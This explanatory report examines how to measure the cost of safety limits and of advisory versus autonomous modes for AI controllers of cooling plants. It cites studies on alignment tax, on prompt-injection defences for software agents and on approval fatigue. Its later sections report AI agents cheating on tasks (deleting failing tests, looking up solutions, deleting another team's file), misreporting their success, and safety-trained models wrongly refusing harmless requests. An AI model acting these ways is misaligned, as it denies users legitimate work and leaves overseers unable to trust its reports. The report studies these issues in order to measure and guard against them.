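The best evidence for Mathur's view is the EPRI survey, although it counted systems still in use and didn't compare savings. US utilities had installed optimisers on 280 to 300 coal-fired units since the early 1990s. By 2005 the optimisers were still running on only 100 to 130 of those units, all in closed-loop mode. EPRI based these estimates on contacts with 15 utilities, which together had optimisers on about 100 units.

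The advisory product Ultramax had about 65 installations, all of which had stopped. If all of these were at coal-fired units, the other products had 215 to 235 installations, of which between 43% and 60% were still running. A plausible explanation is that an autonomous optimiser keeps working until somebody turns it off, while an advisory one stops having any effect as soon as people stop acting on its advice.

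Ultramax is only one product, though, and a competitor had bought the company that made it. The ability to run automatically didn't keep GNOCIS in wide use either. Its successor, GNOCIS Plus, can run in both modes, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, but EPRI found it in use at only one of about 20 plants. That finding is more credible because EPRI had helped pay for the original GNOCIS.

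Utilities abandoned optimisers for many reasons that had little to do with whether the software advised operators or controlled the plant itself. Some plants installed equipment that removes NOx from the exhaust, so they no longer needed software to reduce it. Others replaced parts of the boiler and didn't want to pay for recalibration. Some operators feared for their jobs. Several successful projects ended when the engineer who looked after the software moved to another plant, as happened with GNOCIS at the Kingston station in Tennessee.

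Differences in how long each mode stays in use could easily outweigh a mode gap measured in a short trial. Suppose advice saves 1% of a plant's fuel in its first year, after which the operators stop using it, while an autonomous system with tighter limits saves 0.6% a year for five years. A one-year trial would show a mode gap of 0.4 percentage points in favour of advice. Over five years, advice would save an average of only 0.2% a year, so the autonomous system would be ahead by 0.4 points.

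The manager's 10% figure has the same weakness, since it comes from a single summer when the advice was new. The trial's acceptance log would show whether operators were already following less of the advice by the end.

### Advice that lasted

Coal blending at the Keephills power station in Alberta is a counterexample to "hardly ever". In *Demonstration of an Advanced Integrated Control System for Simultaneous Emissions Reduction*, Shea, Sehgal and colleagues (2002) described two advisory products that their company, Praxis Engineers, installed there. One, Coalogic, tracked coal from five seams through the yard and advised staff how to blend it. Coal from some seams produced darker smoke, which could force the plant to cut its output to stay within its limits.

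The plant had lost as much as 70,000 megawatt-hours of generation to these cuts in 1995. With Coalogic the annual loss fell below 10,000 megawatt-hours. The plant's owner saved about $2 million in the first year, and the savings continued. By 2002 Praxis had installed Coalogic at 30 boilers. EPRI's survey probably missed such installations because it mainly covered software that optimises a generating unit while it runs.

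The size of the improvement is uncertain. Shea and colleagues compared the later years with an especially bad year, so the losses would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The plant also upgraded its boiler and its coal changed during the project, and either change could have made the smoke cleaner.

The plant didn't follow the boiler settings that the other product, Optifire, recommended. Shea and colleagues attributed this mainly to the boiler upgrades and the change in coal, which had made NOx less of a concern. Staff still used the software to monitor heat rate and costs.

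The difference between the two products suggests where people are most likely to keep following advice. People already had to move the coal, so following Coalogic only changed how they did it. They also had time to think about each blend, and a bad one could visibly reduce output. Boiler settings need frequent small changes, each with a benefit too small for an operator to notice. Cooling plants involve both kinds of decision. An operator might keep following advice about which chillers to run each day, but tire of adjusting a setpoint by half a degree every hour.

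### What each case can support

None of these cases changed only the mode or only the limits, so the manager cannot use any of them to correct the 10%.

| Case | Mode | Limits | Baseline | Result | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaston Unit 4 (Menzies and colleagues) | Autonomous | Excess oxygen outside the software's control | The same unit without GNOCIS, at 250 to 270 MW | Boiler efficiency up by nearly 0.4 points | Direct control probably helped; no mode gap or constraint cost |
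| Baldwin (James and colleagues) | Autonomous, with advice alongside | Minimum flame signal, margin below the NOx cap, many settings disabled | Hours with the optimisers off, about two years earlier | Heat rate 0.33% better as measured, 0.67% after adjustment | Probably a small gain at Units 1 and 2; the cause of the shortfall is unknown |
| Refineries and chemical plants (Control Global) | Autonomous | Set by the plant's staff | Not stated | Payback in less than a month to two years | An expert's opinion that advice doesn't last, without measurements |
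| US coal-fired units (EPRI) | Both | Varied by plant | None, because the survey counted systems in use | 100 to 130 of 280 to 300 still running, all autonomous | Advisory use may lapse sooner; no comparison of savings |
| Coal blending at Keephills (Shea and colleagues) | Advisory | Limits on dark smoke | Lost output in 1995, a bad year | Annual loss down from 70,000 to under 10,000 MWh | Advice can last when decisions are slow; the size of the benefit is uncertain |

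## What alignment-tax research measures, for models and for software agents

None of the industrial cases measured how much safety limits reduce performance. AI researchers have measured a related effect, called the alignment tax or safety tax, in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A plant manager can't apply their figures to cooling but can borrow some of their methods. Studies of software agents, which act on a computer instead of only answering questions, are closer to the manager's problem because many test the same AI with and without a limit.

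### Three taxes and a measure of extra computing

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax. OpenAI then observed it while training InstructGPT, its first widely used model for following instructions. The trained model did worse than the original on some standard tests of translation and question answering. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the decline.

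In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI, describes three kinds of alignment tax. The performance tax is how much worse the aligned model is at a stated capability. The development tax is the money, staff time and computing that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, Leike roughly guessed this at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. For an AI controlling a cooling plant, the equivalents are the constraint cost, the engineers' time spent writing and testing limits, and the months the AI spends as an adviser before anyone lets it act.

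Leike also suggests expressing the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to regain the lost performance. For example, if the model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer (best-of-2) to catch up, it uses twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%.

In Leike's other example, the aligned model needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one attempt on the rest. Leike calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but this includes the first attempt on those tasks, which the unaligned model also makes. The aligned model averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per task, so it uses 30% more compute. If first attempts counted, the tax for best-of-2 would be 200%.

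The measure has the advantage of converting test scores into money, but it assumes that there is a way to pick out the best answer and that extra attempts produce different answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that the second assumption can fail. Liu asked a model each question ten times, both before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The share of questions for which all ten answers were much alike rose from 1.0% before the training to 28.5% after it. On those questions, more attempts would regain very little. Liu treats the loss of variety as an alignment tax in its own right, and found much less of it in some other model families.

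The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises scores on standard tests. When people compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's users, they preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same kind of training that made models worse at translation also made them much better at doing what users asked. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which excludes a negative tax.

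### How much reasoning ability safety training removes

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took one that developers had already trained to reason, then trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They did this separately with two sets of examples. One had a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, and the other had long reasoning. They measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, along with the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

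| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before it was trained to reason. Training on the longer examples lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left the model much less safe than the short refusals did.

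The 7-point loss is uncertain because one of the three tests, a mathematics competition called AIME, has only 30 questions. The model went from 12 right to 9, and because the average gives each test equal weight, that drop of three correct answers accounts for nearly half of the loss.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable, but the results for their other two models don't fully support this. After training on the longer examples, one lost a single point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because the second model became no safer, its loss of accuracy was a failure of the method rather than a trade-off for safety.

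Later work suggests that much of the loss comes from how the training examples are written. Xie and colleagues used a smaller version of the same model and found that training on the short refusals cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model rewrote the examples in its own words before training, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. Rewriting avoided about three quarters of the loss, but the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another set of examples, rewriting left accuracy only 3.4 points higher than training on the originals did.

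Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and claimed to have effectively eliminated the tax. They train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. Whenever a safety update would work against reasoning, they remove the conflicting part of the update. They also give the tax a formal definition. If *J*₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*₁ is its score afterwards,

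tax = max(0, *J*₀ − *J*₁).

This definition counts every gain as zero, which biases the average tax upwards. Suppose safety training has no effect, and chance alone moves each score up or down by 2 points. Half of the tests would show a tax of 2 and half a tax of 0, so the average tax would be 1 point. Studies that measure constraint costs should record gains as negative values to avoid this bias.

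Average scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed in the three smaller models that Sun and colleagues trained:

| Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 |

These results are encouraging, but the "after" models were also trained on mathematics and coding, which may have hidden some of the loss from safety training. A fairer comparison would use a model with the same mathematics and coding training but no safety training. The middle model's score on one coding test also fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which the averages don't show.

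Sun and colleagues also tested how often a model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate was 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after it, or 22.3% with extra training to reduce wrongful refusals. The middle model's scores in the table appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because their safety results match. The reasoning scores alone would suggest that safety training had barely affected this model's performance. Everyday requests rarely look harmful, so the refusal rate in normal use would be far lower.

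Small differences in either direction deserve little weight. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also warn that the best models now score so close together on many popular tests that the gaps between them may mean little. A safety tax could be hard to detect on such a test.

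### What carries over to a controller

The best of these studies use a matched comparison. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tests whether safety training worsens a model's answers more for speakers of some languages than for others. A model may answer poorly in a language because of its safety training, or because it never learned the language well. The study separates these causes by comparing each aligned model with its unaligned counterpart on harmless questions. A plant trial that changes only the limits uses the same kind of comparison.

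The manager should also name the capability that a limit is thought to reduce. InstructGPT was worse at translation but better at following instructions, so "the alignment tax on InstructGPT" has no single value. A temperature cap may likewise make the chillers use more energy and the fans use less.

Leike's idea of measuring a loss in terms of resources suits a plant well, because energy is already a resource. In the first constructed plant, the narrow limits raised the AI's monthly energy use from 740 to 820 MWh, so the same cooling took 80 ÷ 740 = 10.8% more energy. The constraint cost of 8 percentage points is the same 80 MWh divided by the baseline. Either figure is fine as long as the reader knows which it is.

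The size of the tax from safety training, such as a loss of 31 points in mathematics, is no guide to the tax from capping a controller's setpoint. Safety training changes the model itself, so it can affect abilities unrelated to safety. A cap removes some of the controller's options but leaves its model unchanged.

Most alignment-tax studies also test both models in the same mode, in which the models answer questions and nobody acts on the answers. No operator can reject a bad answer or ignore a good one, so the studies contain no execution effect and can't reveal a mode gap.

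### Software agents with and without limits

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files, send emails or pay bills. Its limits resemble those on a plant controller. Permissions restrict which actions it can take, and approval steps make it wait for a person to agree before it acts. A sandbox confines it to a closed-off part of a computer, where its mistakes can do little damage. Other defences protect it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

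*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested the same models with and without about a dozen such defences. The authors' own system, also called ToolFence, first turns the user's request into a list of permissions. If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named on a bill, the agent may make that payment once, but it can't send the $100 to another account. A rule-based monitor checks every action against the list. When the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate language model decides whether the user's request justifies it.

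The results for one model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that includes banking, show how much the cost depends on the choice of defence:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
| Spotlighting | 70.1% | 58.3% | 11.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 45.2% | 0% |

ToolFence and CaMeL both stopped every attack in this test, but ToolFence reduced task completion by 2 points and CaMeL by 23. CaMeL keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted text and tracks where each piece of data came from, which evidently prevented the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues designed ToolFence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

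Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, raised the completion rate by 3.8 points. A gain is plausible because the marks may help the agent keep track of its task even when nobody is attacking it. But on three other sets of tasks, the same model's completion rate changed by −1.1, +2.9 and −0.1 points, so deployers can't count on a gain.

Whether ToolFence is worth using depends partly on how common attacks are. If *p* is the share of tasks that come under attack, the undefended agent completes 66.3 − 11.1*p* percent of its tasks and the defended one completes 64.3 − 2.2*p* percent. The two rates are equal when *p* = 2.0 ÷ 8.9, or about 22%. Few deployers face that many attacks. But this calculation counts only completed tasks, and a single successful attack might empty a bank account, so the defence could be worthwhile at a much lower attack rate.

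Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using another model and a different set of attacks. Without the ability to add permissions during a task, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the full system. Fixing the permission list in advance therefore lowered task completion by 8.5 points and barely improved safety. The fixed list failed in the same way as the limits that Luo and colleagues had to relax on their cooling plant, because nobody can list every legitimate action beforehand.

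### Wrongly blocked actions, delay and human time

Task completion rates don't capture all the ways safety limits reduce an agent's usefulness. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how often controls blocked legitimate work. The controls checked each action against written rules and ran approved actions in a sandbox. At first they appeared to deny 20.4% of 54 ordinary operations, such as reading files. After reviewing each case, Jing lowered the figure to 11.1%, or 6 of the 54. With so few operations, the 95% range is wide, from about 5% to 22%. The figure covers the rules and the sandbox together, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the sandbox alone blocks.

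Even a modest rate of wrongful denials can disrupt many multi-step tasks. If each action had an independent 11.1% chance of being wrongly denied, only about 31% (0.889¹⁰) of ten-step tasks would finish without a wrongful denial. Real denials probably cluster, because a rule that blocks one legitimate action will block others like it. An agent may also find another permitted way to finish the task. The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor guide to the number of failed tasks, and a deployer should record both.

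Checks also take time. Li and colleagues timed a subset of runs, in which ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. At those rates, a task that takes the undefended agent two minutes would take just over three minutes with ToolFence and about 26 with CaMeL.

Approval by a person usually adds far more delay than an automatic check, and the delay can be much longer than the time the person spends. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes of computing for a task and asks for approval 20 times. Each request takes 15 seconds to read, but the agent waits two minutes on average for an answer because the person is doing something else. The task then takes 50 minutes instead of ten and uses five minutes of the person's time. A company that runs many agents at once might not mind the delay, but it still has to pay for that time.

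*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, found that most considered supervising agents demanding, even when the agents reduced their workload. It recommends that managers count supervision as work and set aside time for it. A comparison of agents with and without approval steps should also count supervision as work, because otherwise the approvals will appear to take no effort.

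People often respond to the burden of approval requests by reviewing them less carefully or letting the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

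*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a larger study, tracked this over time in 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments, and the time to complete a review grew about 3.5 times. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Some may have learned which agent-written changes were safe to approve without close review, but fewer comments and longer completion times look more like overload, which would mean the approval step was delaying work more while catching fewer problems.

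Any comparison of advisory and autonomous modes depends on whether operators actually review the AI's recommendations. An operator who accepts 98% of them may be getting excellent advice or may have stopped reading it. If the operator has stopped reading, the plant is in autonomous mode with an added delay, even if it is set to advisory mode. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking the quality of a sample of reviews, as well as recording delays, edits and rejections, which the plant's log already covers. To check review quality, a manager could have a second engineer re-examine a few accepted recommendations each week.

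### How forbidden shortcuts inflate the unrestricted score

A limit can also appear to reduce performance because the unrestricted agent was cheating. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its tasks without a limit, but 8 of those 70 percentage points come from forbidden shortcuts, such as deleting a test that its code had failed. With a limit that blocks these shortcuts, it passes 64%. The overall pass rate falls by 6 points, but the share of tasks done properly rises by 2 points, from 62% to 64%.

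The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. On average across the test's 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

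An unrestricted score therefore means something quite different for Astra than for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates are too uncertain for fine comparisons, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8% for a model measured at 4.1%. A deployer also can't subtract them from a score on another test, because the agent may have different opportunities to cheat there and an agent that cheats doesn't always pass.

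The only reliable correction is to check the passing runs for cheating. Kouremetis (2026) did this for 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* reports that the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating included looking up published solutions. If a sandbox had cut off the internet and the pass rate had dropped to 26.1%, the sandbox would have appeared to reduce performance by 15.4 percentage points, even though it prevented no legitimate work.

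Deleting the cheated passes can overcorrect, because some models that looked up an answer might have found it without looking it up if forced to try. The 26.1% is therefore a minimum for what the models could do within the rules, and the true figure lies between 26.1% and 41.5%.

How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. So a single agent's unrestricted score may include less cheating than the same model would produce in a team.

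In everyday use the inflation may be smaller but still large enough to matter. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. That is as large as ToolFence's task-completion loss, so a deployer who relied on agents' own reports could mistake one for the other.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) has urged evaluators to search the records of agents' runs for cheating. NIST used both software and human review in its own searches, and cautions that it may still have missed some cases. A simpler version of the problem arises in a cooling plant if an AI operating within wide limits saves energy by letting the supply water exceed its maximum temperature. If narrower limits prevent this, the manager should not count the missed savings as a loss.

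### Reserving costly safeguards for the riskiest actions

Some people in AI safety propose using expensive safeguards only where a mistake would be catastrophic. A company might use a slow, heavily checked agent to change its main database and an ordinary one for everything else. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of an action by *m*, and the company applies it to a share *s* of its actions, the average cost is

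1 + *s* × (*m* − 1).

If a safeguard makes an action 100 times as expensive, using it on one action in 1,000 raises the total cost by 9.9% (1 + 0.001 × 99 = 1.099), compared with 9,900% if it is used on every action. Leike makes a similar point about using AI for alignment research. If that work took 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11% of the original development cost.

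The sum is right, but it assumes that the company can identify the risky actions for free and without mistakes. Suppose a screening program examines every action, adding 5% to its cost, and catches all the risky ones. If it also flags 1% of the harmless actions by mistake, the expensive safeguard applies to about 1.1% of actions instead of 0.1%:

| Situation | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect, free identification | 9.9% |
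| Perfect identification, with screening at 5% | 14.9% |
| The same screening, with 1% false alarms | 114% |

Nearly all of the overhead in the last row comes from false alarms. The overhead would also rise if risky actions took longer than average. If they used ten times as much computing as other actions, the overhead would be about 98% even if identifying them were perfectly accurate and required no computing.

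Missed risks are harder to quantify. Judging actions one by one can also be insufficient, because an action that is harmless alone may be dangerous as part of a series. Li and colleagues found that ToolFence stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but with the same model, 29.4% of attacks succeeded in a test where they unfolded over many steps. For such harms, a company would have to identify risky tasks as well as risky actions.

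Still, some evidence suggests that selective checking works. In tests of ToolFence's parts, when a language model judged every action, it made 2.8 judgements per task, the agent took 3.6 times as long and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. The full system judged only the actions that its rules didn't cover. With it, there were 0.9 judgements per task, the agent took 1.8 times as long and 5.1% of attacks succeeded. Letting the agent read certain local files without a judgement accounted for much of the saving and had no measurable effect on safety.

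Selective checking may help even more when the checker is a person. Approving 1,000 actions a day at 15 seconds each takes more than four hours, and few people would stay attentive throughout. Approving only the riskiest ten, at five minutes each, takes 50 minutes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends this kind of arrangement, in which low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. It leaves testing whether this improves decisions to future studies.

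A cooling plant could use the same arrangement. Operators might approve each decision to start or stop a chiller, a few times a day, while the AI adjusts temperatures and pump speeds every five minutes within its limits. The plant would then run in advisory mode for the chillers and autonomous mode for everything else, so the manager would have to log the two kinds of action separately to know what each mode had saved.

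## Reporting the results

Suppose the first constructed plant, which uses 1,000 MWh a month under its fixed rules, has finished its trial. It saved 20% in advisory mode and 18% in autonomous mode. A reader who sees only those two figures can't tell whether the 2-point difference came from the safety limits, the change of control, the season or the calculation method, but a one-page report is enough to settle most of this.

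### A completed report

The energy figures below come from the earlier examples, and the other details are invented to fit them. The left-hand columns can serve as a checklist for any plant.

| The trial | |
|---|---|
| System version | Controller 4.1, with its model frozen before the trial |
| Who carried out the actions | Operators in the two advisory modes, the AI in autonomous mode |
| Wide limits | Supply water and chiller setpoint up to 47°F, at least one chiller running |
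| Narrow limits | Both temperatures up to 45°F, at least two chillers running |
| Baseline | The plant's fixed rules, locked for the trial |
| Metric | Electricity used by chillers, pumps and cooling towers, adjusted for weather and load |
| Period | 1 March to 7 November 2026, with 63 days in each mode, drawn by lot; no winter |
| Sites | One |
| Analysis | The plant's energy engineer; an outside engineer repeated it from the raw logs |

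| Measured results | Fixed rules | Wide advisory | Narrow advisory | Narrow autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per month | 1,000 MWh | 800 MWh | 850 MWh | 820 MWh |
| Saving over all hours | – | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Acceptance rate | – | 80% | 80% | – |
| Time in control | – | – | – | 90% |
| Overrides | – | 5% of advice refused | 3% of advice refused | 25 shutdowns |
| Minutes with supply water above 47°F | 20 | 95 | 30 | 40 |

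| Comparison | Result | 95% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode gap | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | Measured |
| Constraint cost with people in charge | 5 points | 3.6 to 6.4 | Measured |
| Execution effect within narrow limits | 3 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | Measured |
| The AI's saving within wide limits | 23 to 30% | None | Estimated, because nobody ran this case |
| Constraint cost for the AI | 5 to 12 points | None | Estimated from the line above |
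| Cooling failures that the narrow limits prevented | Unknown | None | Not measured |

"Measured" here means calculated from metered energy on randomly assigned days. The ranges assume that daily energy use still varies by 4% of the baseline after adjustment and that the days are independent, which gives 1.96 × 4 × √(2 ÷ 63) = 1.4 percentage points on either side.

The estimates have no such range. The 23% figure is based on the assumption that the narrow limits reduce the AI's performance as much as the operators', and the 30% figure is the AI's own forecast.

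The engineers should count limit violations against the same threshold in every mode. If they counted every minute above each mode's own limit, water at 46°F would be a violation in the narrow modes but not in the wide one, and the stricter modes could look less safe. The list of limits should also include any safety margin the software adds for uncertainty.

A fair summary would be: "From March to November, the AI cut cooling energy by 18% when it acted alone within tight safety limits and by 20% when operators carried out its advice within looser limits. Both figures cover all hours and have a margin of error of about 1.4 points."

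A misleading summary would read, "Even within tighter safety limits, the AI saves 20% on its own, as much as it does with operators in charge." Both figures are real measurements, but the AI's 20% covers only the 90% of the time it was in control, while the operators' 20% includes the hours when they ignored the advice.

Calling the 2-point mode gap "the cost of safety" would also mislead, since the estimated constraint cost is at least 5 points.

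### Three ways to express the same gap

The report should give the gap in percentage points, as the share of the saving that autonomous mode keeps, and as the extra energy it uses. Any one of these can mislead without the others, as three invented systems with the same 2-point gap show:

| Saving with advice | Saving under autonomous control | Share of saving kept | Extra energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
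| 20% | 18% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 1% | 33% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 88% | 98% | 20% |

The three rows would look alike if the results were reported only in percentage points. The first row is the constructed plant. In the second, autonomous mode loses two-thirds of the benefit, which sounds disastrous, but the benefit was small and the energy bill hardly changes. The third might be a lighting system that turns lamps off in empty rooms. In autonomous mode it keeps nearly all of its saving but uses a fifth more energy than it would with advice, because its energy use with advice is so low that even a small increase is a large share of it.

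The share kept is also unstable when the saving from advice is small. If the AI saved 0.5% when advising and 1% when acting, the share kept would be 200%, and a slightly different baseline could change that to 150% or 400%.

For the hypothetical plant, the manager could write that autonomous mode saved 2 percentage points less energy than advisory mode, kept 90% of advisory mode's saving, and used 2.5% more energy. The difference is 20 MWh a month, which costs $2,000 at $100 per MWh.

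### "Up to" figures and other flattering choices

The best day's result is a poor summary of the AI's performance because it partly reflects luck. Suppose the AI's true saving were 18% every day, and the daily figures varied around it by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of 63 days would typically show a saving of about 27%, and the best of 365 about 30%, so a longer trial would report a larger saving even if the AI were no better.

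The words "up to" do little to correct the impression. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, showed each of 360 US homeowners one of three versions of an advertisement for windows. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second left out "up to", and the third kept it but added that the average owner saved about 25%.

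Of the people who saw the first version, 48% thought it implied that at least half of users could expect to save about 47%. Of those who saw the version without "up to", 41% thought so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Adding the average helped some readers. About 26% of those who saw it estimated the average saving at 25%, compared with 6% of those who saw only the "up to" claim. But the mean estimate barely moved, from 37.1% to 36.2%. The average was in a box at the bottom of the page, while the "up to" figure of 47% was in large capitals. Engineers may also read more carefully than shoppers in a mall. Still, the experiment is a good reason to put the average in the headline.

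The FTC, the US consumer protection agency that commissioned the study, says advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances. A vendor who advertised "up to 27%" for the constructed plant could not show that. Google's "up to 40 percent" may have been a best case too.

Changing the metric between modes can be just as misleading. Suppose the chillers use 600 of the plant's 1,000 MWh under the fixed rules, and 440 of its 820 MWh under autonomous control. The AI then saves 27% of the chillers' energy but only 18% of the plant's. If the manager had reported the whole plant's savings in advisory mode but only the chillers' savings in autonomous mode, the AI would have seemed to save 7 percentage points more than the operators, when it actually saved 2 points less.

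An analyst might leave out downtime without meaning to hide it, by dropping days with shutdowns as "abnormal". Those days are part of how the plant runs under autonomous control, so the main figure for the saving should cover every hour. The report can also give the saving for only the time the AI was in control, along with how long that was. It should list any days the analyst excluded and the reasons.

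### What clinical guidelines cover

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting how people use AI advice. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small, early studies in which an AI system's advice affects real patients. It excludes shadow mode and systems that replace people's decisions, so the equivalent study in a plant is an advisory trial.

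CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials, usually larger and later ones. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 AI items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for such trials. Their examples of AI output include closed-loop actions, such as adjusting a drug infusion, so CONSORT-AI can also apply to autonomous mode.

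Several items in each checklist concern the human's role:

| | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 5b: how people reached the final decision, and who made it | 5(vi): how the AI's outputs contributed to decisions |
| Whether people followed the AI | 10a and 12: how much they used it, how often they agreed with it, and why they departed from it | 5(vi): differences between how people made decisions and how the trial planned it |
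| Users' skills | 3c, 9b and 14b: training, characteristics and learning curves | 5(iv) and 5(vi): expertise needed to handle the inputs and understand the outputs |

DECIDE-AI is the better model for a plant's advisory report because it covers the reasons for rejecting advice. Vasey and colleagues also treat users as study participants, since users' experience can affect the results. A plant could likewise report how many operators took part, how long they had worked there, and whether a few of them accounted for most of the rejections.

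Both checklists also cover system versions and errors. Neither has a separate item for the limits on an AI's actions, although CONSORT's requirement to describe a treatment well enough for others to repeat it arguably covers them. Neither requires separate results for advisory and autonomous modes, and DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional. A hospital could therefore complete either checklist without measuring a mode gap. Vasey and colleagues also caution that following DECIDE-AI isn't evidence of a well-designed study.

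Published work often leaves out the human side. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, checked 19 studies of AI for diagnosing glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI checklist. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the general items, such as objectives and funding, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. About half of the studies came out before the checklist existed, so the low score reflects what researchers leave out when nobody asks for it, rather than a failure to follow the checklist.

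The 2020 and 2022 editions are still current. In August 2026, neither EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* nor its *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* listed a revision of either checklist. But CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of the main CONSORT checklist, which *CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has replaced. The new items include how researchers assessed harms and how they delivered the treatment, according to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a summary from a European clinical research network. Researchers running an AI trial now have to combine the 2025 checklist with AI items written for the 2010 version.

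### Whether any law requires results by mode

No law or standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to require a plant to report its AI's results separately for advisory and autonomous modes. The energy measurement standards cover how to calculate a saving, regardless of whether an operator or the AI carried out the actions.

The closest official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies for owners of critical infrastructure. It distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control, and urges more caution with active AI. It also advises owners to log the AI's decisions, track its performance, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. An owner who did all this would have most of the data needed to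 report results separately for passive and active use, but the recommendations on testing and oversight don't include publishing such a report. CISA and its partners also note that current international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office-type computer systems, not industrial equipment.

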